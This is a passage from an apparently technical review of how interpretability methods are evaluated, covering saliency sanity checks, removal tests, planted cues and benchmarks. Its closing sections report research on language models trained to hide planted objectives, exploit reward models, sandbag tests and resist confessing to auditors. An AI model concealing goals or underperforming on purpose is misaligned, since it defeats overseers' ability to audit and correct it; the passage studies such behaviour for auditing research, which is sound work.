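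It does not follow that the new maps are more faithful for trained networks, and the rule can remove pixels that matter. Suppose a linear classifier has three classes and two pixels, which contribute these amounts to each class score:

| Class | Left pixel | Right pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Wolf | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Cat | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The classifier outputs "husky", which has twice the score of either alternative. Wolf scores higher than husky on the left pixel and cat scores higher than husky on the right, so the map for husky keeps neither pixel and is blank. But removing the left pixel would leave husky with 3 and cat with 4, so the classifier's output would change. Gradient times input returns $(5, 3)$, which is a more useful explanation here.

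Judging by eye, Gupta and Arora describe their maps for trained networks as comparable in quality to those of gradient times input, and say that competition "possibly" improves them. Passing the randomisation tests can't show how good the maps are, because Gupta and Arora designed the method to pass, and the result can be predicted from the $1 - 1/k$ argument. In the final version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn of a similar problem: researchers who tune a method's settings for low similarity may end up choosing the noisiest ones. Gupta and Arora call for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

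### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the parameter test instead of the methods. Their "smooth" version reduces noise before comparing the maps. It makes $N$ copies of the picture with a little random noise, computes a map of each copy for the original network ($e_i$) and for the randomised one ($\hat e_i$), and measures the similarity $\rho$ of the two averages:

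$$\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat e_i\right)$$

The results had mostly settled by $N = 50$. Gradient-based methods did worse than in the original test, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while guided backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine tenths of the difference remained on both networks, so the noise removed by averaging explains only a small part of it. Averaging also means that the test no longer examines the maps that users see.

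The team randomised the network from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, because this destroys the lower layers' signals first. On both networks, accuracy fell to chance after the first step in either order. SSIM fell faster with bottom-up randomisation, and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed more. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with a fully random network, so they can differ only in the intermediate steps, which Hedström and colleagues suggest it may be simpler to skip.

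Their "efficient" version does this, and doesn't measure similarity at all. It measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation. The tester sorts the map's scores into $B$ bins, finds the share $p_i$ of the scores in each bin, and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall in a few bins and high when they are evenly spread. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the randomised map $\hat e$:

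$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{result} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For example, suppose there are four bins, and 90% of the original map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another. The entropy is 0.325. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly over all four bins, the entropy rises to 1.386, and the result is $(1.386 - 0.325)/0.325 \approx 3.3$. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They treat a higher result as better because they expect a random network's map to contain less information and so look more disordered.

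This version avoids the problem with pure noise, because the entropy of noise is already high and can barely rise. But it doesn't measure where the scores are. The maps $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ have the same entropy, so a method would get 0 if randomisation moved all the importance from one pixel to the other. This version also penalises maps that go blank. In the two-pixel network, Grad-CAM correctly returns $(0, 0)$ when the top weight becomes negative, and would get −1, the lowest possible result. Gupta and Arora's method would also do badly, although its nearly blank maps do so well on the original test.

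Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on ImageNet, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, using a small network, LeNet. No method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's result. The random map did worse than in the original test, but in some settings it still ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, so the revised test is not a reliable way to rank methods.

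The team also measured the consistency of all three versions. A consistent test should give stable results after a tiny change to the picture or the weights, and clearly different ones after a disruptive change, but it could still rank the methods wrongly. The team compared the versions on four sets of methods for each combination of network and dataset. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but its lead over the original was sometimes as small as 0.001, and no version scored above 0.74 out of 1.

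### What survives of the original test

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its predictions, and therefore its explanations. They argue that researchers should use the similarity score only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. By this standard, all ten methods in Hedström and colleagues' experiments pass, including guided backpropagation, because their maps all changed to some degree.

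When a map fails the check by staying the same after full randomisation, as guided backpropagation's map of the child's X-ray did, either the method or the task could be responsible, by Yona and Greenfeld's argument. Either way, the map cannot show what the network learned in training, even if it happens to be correct. This is a reason to reject the method for that use, though not for every use.

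Even a yes-or-no test needs a standard for how much similarity to expect by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, randomises a model's weights with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, and the random models' maps with each other. The second comparison shows how much similarity the input and the architecture produce on their own, as the figure of 0.424 does for integrated gradients on MNIST. *GNN-VIEW* also compares both kinds of map with the input, which can reveal a method that mostly copies it.

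Without such controls, researchers can read similar results in opposite ways. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.56 between a steering model's maps before and after full randomisation. It concludes that the maps depend substantially on the trained weights, and attributes the remaining similarity to the input. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection in photographs, reports correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 for SmoothGrad after randomising only the top layers, and concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails.

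The lower layers were still trained at that stage, so a faithful map could also have stayed similar. After full randomisation, the difference was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticism and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. But it randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, and describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as performing "best".

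## Removing the highlighted inputs to test an explanation

A removal test checks whether the parts of an input that a map highlights matter to the network, which the randomisation tests don't do because they compare maps with one another. The tester deletes or blurs parts of the input in order of their claimed importance and records how far the class score falls. If the map has the order right, the score should fall quickly. Heo and colleagues used a test of this kind to show that an altered network's maps were false, and Binder and colleagues found that such tests rank methods very differently from the randomisation tests.

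### The area over the perturbation curve

Bach and colleagues first tried the idea on black-and-white pictures by flipping pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced 9-by-9 squares of pixels with random colours, starting with the square the map ranked highest. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the class score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

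$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the pictures. A higher AOPC is better. Samek and colleagues used $L = 100$, which replaces about 16% of each picture.

Suppose a network computes the score $3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ for a picture whose three pixels have the values $(1, 8, 2)$. The score is $3 + 8 + 4 = 15$. The gradient map is $(3, 1, 2)$, which ranks the left pixel first and the middle pixel last. Gradient times input gives $(3, 8, 4)$, which is the opposite order. If the tester removes pixels by setting them to zero, the results are:

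| Map | Order of removal | Score after each step | Drop from 15 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | left, right, middle | 15, 12, 8, 0 | 0, 3, 7, 15 | 6.25 |
| Gradient times input | middle, right, left | 15, 7, 3, 0 | 0, 8, 12, 15 | 8.75 |

Gradient times input therefore does better.

*RISE* (2018) introduced two related measures. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed from the picture, most important first, so a small area is good. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as pixels are added to an empty picture in that order, so a large area is good.

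### Lost information or damage

A photograph covered in squares of random colour is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's score for it may fall because the squares hide information the network needs, or because the network handles unfamiliar images badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much of the drop in accuracy after removing pixels occurs because the network was never trained on such pictures. They took a ResNet-50 that was 76.7% accurate on ImageNet and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original drop came from the first network's lack of training on altered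 pictures.

Removing pixels in any order damages the picture, so a tester can compare a map's order with a random one, as Samek and colleagues did. This only partly corrects for the damage, because the amount depends on the pattern of removed pixels. Following a noisy map removes isolated pixels, while following a smooth one removes a solid patch. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that isolated replacements themselves lower the score, in addition to the drop caused by losing information.

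A map can also do well on this test by finding pixels that disrupt the network when changed, even if those pixels did not lead to the original prediction. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients made the network's score fall by far the fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that cause a network to make errors.

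### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained on pictures with the same kind of damage, a fall in its accuracy should mostly reflect lost information.

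The first test used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which were informative, and the worst possible ranking, with the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all twelve useless features had been removed.

The main experiment used ImageNet and photographs of birds and food. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination. They compared the methods with a random order and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. Lower accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels.

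| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Hooker and colleagues write that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random order at every level of removal, but their figures show that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they removed 10% of the inputs. The gradient passes the randomisation tests, but in this test its ranking was no more useful than a random one.

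Part of the reason was that pixels with large negative scores came last in the order. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the map of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps, did far better than everything else. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

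### Objections to retraining

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR is more a measure of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose two pixels always carry the same information and a network uses only the left one. A correct map gives the left pixel all the importance. If the tester removes that pixel and retrains, the new network can use the one on the right and be just as accurate, so the correct map looks worthless.

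Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network, which would make a good ROAR result meaningful even if a bad one may not be. They add that redundant features should show up as a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is removed.

However, a map can get a good result for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed random pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer much of what a missing pixel showed, but it can't do this for a large missing block.

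Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it lowered the average accuracy, which counts as a better result on ROAR, in 76 of 81 comparisons. The effect was inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found Grad-CAM among the best methods on ROAR and suggested that its smooth maps might be the reason. When the researchers smoothed the maps of their own method, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore also come partly from the shape of the regions they remove.

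Two later tests were designed to avoid ROAR's problems. ROAD is a variant meant to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the class, as a bird-shaped hole might. But blurring improved ROAD results too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network so that inputs with parts removed are less unlike its training data. This still changes the network, though less than training a new one from scratch.

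### Choosing what to put in the gap

To remove a pixel from an image, the tester has to replace it with another value, because the network requires a value at every position. The choice of replacement can determine which saliency map scores best.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the tester lowers each pixel by 1 instead of setting it to zero. The total drops are then 0, 3, 5 and 6 for the gradient's order, and 0, 1, 3 and 6 for the order from gradient times input. The gradient now wins, with an AOPC of 3.5 against 2.5. Each map correctly ranks the pixels by a different measure. Gradient times input uses what each pixel adds compared with black, and the gradient uses the effect of a small change.

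In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same split in linear models. Gradient times input and integrated gradients score best on deletion if the replacement is zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad score best if the tester adds uniform noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with replacements that included noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings varied so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

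The insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from pictures very unlike the training data. A map could therefore score well mainly by quickly making the picture resemble the training data.

A realistic replacement isn't always better. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a tester removes the snow and has an image generator fill the gap, the generator will probably paint more snow, and the network will lose no information. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also made the pictures less familiar. The team's own replacement is a picture generated so that the network's last layer receives values close to zero. It gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the pictures familiar,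 but a tester would need a new one for every network.

The same choice arises with text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports AOPC both for deleting words and for replacing them with a padding symbol, because the results may differ.

### Whether removal measures agree

If several removal measures track faithfulness, they should roughly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, with an edge detector as a control. They measured AOPC in the usual order, removing the most important pixels first, and in reverse. In the reverse order, a good map should make the score fall slowly.

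The two orders gave opposite rankings. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. An edge detector can do well in this second order without using the network, because it gives low importance to areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object.

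Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order from picture to picture. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. The method with the best average over 10,000 pictures may therefore not produce the best map for a particular picture, such as the scan a doctor is looking at. The experiment covers one small network, and the team presents it as evidence that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

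Some of the disagreement would remain even if the measurements were perfect. For text, researchers often use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. Suppose a model reads a film review that contains "superb", "wonderful" and "funny". The model adds 0.6 to the probability of "positive" if "superb", "wonderful" or both are present, and 0.3 if "funny" is, for a total of 0.9.

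| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| funny | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

"Funny" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but "superb" is better by sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures, and a third based on how well a map predicts changes in the score, can reverse one another's rankings. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which changes to the input should count, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. This seems right for the film review, where the measures test different things. But it doesn't justify a ranking that changes with the colour of the replacement pixels, unless the user has a reason to care about that colour.

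For language models, how the output is measured also matters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and records how often the predicted class changes, instead of how far its probability falls. The paper notes that Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of zeroing features, should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures the fall in probability, but may lose this advantage when the test counts only class changes.

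### What a removal test can catch

Removal tests can reject false maps that pass the randomisation tests, such as those from the method that runs Grad-CAM and then swaps left and right. In the two-pixel network, whose score of 3 comes entirely from the left pixel, removing the pixels in the correct order gives score drops of 0, 3 and 3, and an AOPC of 2. The swapped order gives drops of 0, 0 and 3, and an AOPC of 1.

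But a removal test uses only the order of the scores. Viering and colleagues' trick changed the two-pixel map from $(3, 0)$ to $(10003, 10000)$, which looks flat to a user. The left pixel still ranks first, so the AOPC doesn't change. The test would be much more likely to catch their smiley face, because a fixed picture ranks the pixels in the same order for every input.

A developer may also have prepared the model to pass this test. The model in Slack and colleagues' attack detected altered inputs and treated them differently. An image classifier could similarly learn to recognise grey patches and lower its score when they cover the regions that a false map highlights. An auditor could make this harder by testing with several replacements, including some the developer could not predict.

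Researchers can also design a method to do well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises a map for the insertion and deletion curves, and evaluates it with two kinds of replacement for the removed inputs because the results depend on settings like this one. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but the map may do worse with an untested replacement.

Even a correct ranking gives little information about how the network reaches its answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along one path of removal, and the paper examines the network's internal computation separately. For example, one network might recognise huskies by the colour of their eyes and another by the distance between them. Explanations of both networks could rank the eyes first and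 get the same AOPC, although the networks would make different mistakes on a husky with brown eyes.

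## Testing methods on models whose workings are known

Testers who remove pixels or randomise weights don't know what a correct explanation would look like. Researchers can avoid this problem by building or training a model to rely on something they chose in advance, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray that decides the diagnosis. They then check whether an interpretation method, or a person using one, correctly identifies this planted ground truth. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of pictures, in which only one picture mattered, are a small example.

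Scoring an interpretation method against a planted fact is fair only if the model relies on that fact and nothing else, which has proved hard to arrange.

### Planting a false cue in photographs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

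They then used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two answer keys. The strict key puts all the importance on the background. The relaxed key starts from the method's own map of the empty background and blanks out the area where the animal stands. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed key, and the team concluded that saliency maps can reveal this kind of fault.

On the strict key, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.06 and VarGrad 0.08. VarGrad had the highest score on the relaxed key, 0.98. The relaxed key is easier because it partly compares a method with itself, and an edge detector would probably do well on it too.

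In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same kind of data and found that it could be highly accurate on the background alone, the animal alone, or both together. Such a model may well use the animal, so the strict key could penalise a method for correctly highlighting it.

Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making everything except the planted cue useless. They keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it for the other of the two classes. A model that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

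$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and $p^*$ is 50%. The researchers then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. A model that reaches 95% accuracy on new pictures must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the pictures predicts the label.

A model can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can classify both kinds using only the top edge, so a map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative picture may be correct. The answer key therefore covers every area that any of the cues could occupy.

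The team trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. In 70% of the runs, the network was more than 95% accurate. For these networks, nearly all the importance in a map should fall in the area of the cue. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM, the gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance on the cue when the cue covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing.

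The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The trained model was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Some researchers treat a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. In this model, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words, so the attention weights barely reflected the model's reliance on them.

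### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but an engineer checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what difference this makes. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

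They checked each planted cue directly by adding it to pictures from other classes and counting how often the model switched to the cue's class. They used a model as a faulty example if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as a normal one if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

On pictures with a tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted the tag, but so did the normal models' maps. The table shows how similar the gradient maps were, measured by SSIM, to an answer key that puts all the importance on the tag.

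| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the match was closer when the model did not use the tag. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would have had little reason to conclude that the model was using it. The methods were also poor at revealing that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

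To imitate an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag, the team compared the faulty model's maps with a normal model's on pictures without a tag. For guided backpropagation on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75, so the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. For the gradient it was only 0.37, which the researchers class as weak similarity. But the difference doesn't help the engineer much, because she has no normal model to compare with, two normal models might differ as much, and a map of a picture without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

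*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale when the user doesn't know the cue. It is more hopeful, arguing that some of these types may be effective.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes.

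The median rating of the faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the models. When the researchers warned participants about possible false cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other two. In the 2020 study, 54 participants were similarly unsure about a model that relied on backgrounds. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

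Interpretation methods therefore did best when someone already suspected the cue, which is when they are least needed. Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to check the cues they had planted. The strongest argument for using an interpretation method is that it can point to a cue nobody suspected, and these experiments offer little evidence that it can.

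### Programs compiled into transformers

A false cue shows what a model relies on but not how it computes its answer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) specifies the whole computation, using a compiler that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. Language models are usually transformers, which are networks that read text as a series of tokens. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position.

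One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled transformer, the first MLP layer writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and the second attention layer averages these numbers over the positions so far. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and exist only because the architecture requires them. The model keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the token is an "x", and one holds the fraction.

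A tester can therefore check each claim in a detailed account of this model. For example, a method that attributes the averaging to the first attention layer is wrong.

Compiled models are much neater than trained ones. Tracr stores each variable separately, while trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. Lindner and colleagues called their models "not necessarily realistic" and used training to compress some of them, which made them less tidy.

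Because compiled weights are this neat, a method can succeed by learning patterns specific to the compiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated a large set of programs with their compiled weights and trained a network to recover the program from the weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers computed the same function as the original. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this success to the simple form of Tracr's weights, so it is little evidence that the method would work on trained transformers. A different program with the same outputs is correct if the user wants to know what function the transformer computes, but it may be wrong about the steps.

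*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 86 transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit. A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. The paper argues that a method that can't find the circuits in these models won't be faithful on the most advanced language models. This would make *InterpBench* another sanity check. Even a failure is slightly ambiguous, though, because the method could rely on some property that ordinarily trained models have and these lack.

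### Benchmarks without a full answer key

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods mainly on models that nobody built to order. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose four tasks, including arithmetic, school science questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the circuit for a task. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, the researchers define faithfulness as

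$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would be right for an altered input, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for $\varnothing$, then $f$ is 0.75.

A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out components that work against the right answer, $m$ might rise to 5 and $f$ to 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures. On the first, a higher $f$ is better, which suits a user who wants to find the parts that help with a task. On the second, an $f$ closer to 1 is better, which suits a user who wants to know everything the model does. They calculate both over circuits of many sizes so that a method can't score well just by choosing a favourable size.

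This removal test disables a component inside the model by giving it the value it would have had for the altered input. That avoids some of the trouble with grey patches, because the component does take such values. But the test doesn't provide a known correct circuit, so for one of the tasks the team had to train a separate model that did.

Another part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The tester changes the stored value and checks whether the output changes as it should. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples in which the researcher has specified the variable. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, did no better than using the model's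 individual neurons.

The comparison with distributed alignment search is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because their training doesn't specify which variable to find. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders, since using neurons requires no extra training.

MIB keeps part of its test data private to make it harder to tune a method to the answers. Its private sentences for the Mary and John task use names and objects that the public ones don't contain. This protects against memorising the examples, but a method can still be tuned to the four tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on MIB, combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. These improvements may not carry over to other tasks.

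### Auditing a model that hides something

Some researchers plant a behaviour in a model, train it not to admit this, and ask an auditor to find the behaviour. This is close to the regulator's problem, and it tests whether a method is useful as well as correct. Marks and colleagues introduced this "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model for others to investigate, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

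Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) also points out that human auditors vary in skill and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same audit with and without each tool.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested interpretation methods on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them good evasive answers or, for a stronger effect, by also penalising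 confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits for each model and tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

| Tool in addition to chat | Audits that succeeded |
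|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies, without looking inside the model being studied. Without the second model, the same three techniques were no better than chat, and the agent often failed to use them. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

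The tools that use the model's activations helped in only some cases. After the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that learned from conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

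Interpretation tools made a difference in individual cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the prompt-generating tools each succeeded in 15. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the result is weak evidence of how the autoencoder would do on a new model.

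On this evidence, interpretation tools sometimes beat plain questioning, but better questioning beat both. A study that compares an interpretation tool only with an auditor who has no tools could miss this. However, *AuditBench* measures how well an agent used each tool, not how much information the tool provided. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and did not find the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue.

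Questioning also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. In *AuditBench* itself, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

Giving the agent ten guesses also makes the scores hard to interpret. An agent that listed ten common faults of language models without seeing the model would probably name flattery, so its success rate would be a useful comparison.

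A simple alternative can also read activations. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) stored 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, and let an agent search for similar ones and apply a few simple operations, such as averaging. This required no training, yet it matched or beat both sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The tasks included extracting a secret from a model fine-tuned to hide it. A compute-heavy interpretation tool should therefore have to beat simple searches of the same kind of data as well as plain questioning.

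### Marking against earlier human findings

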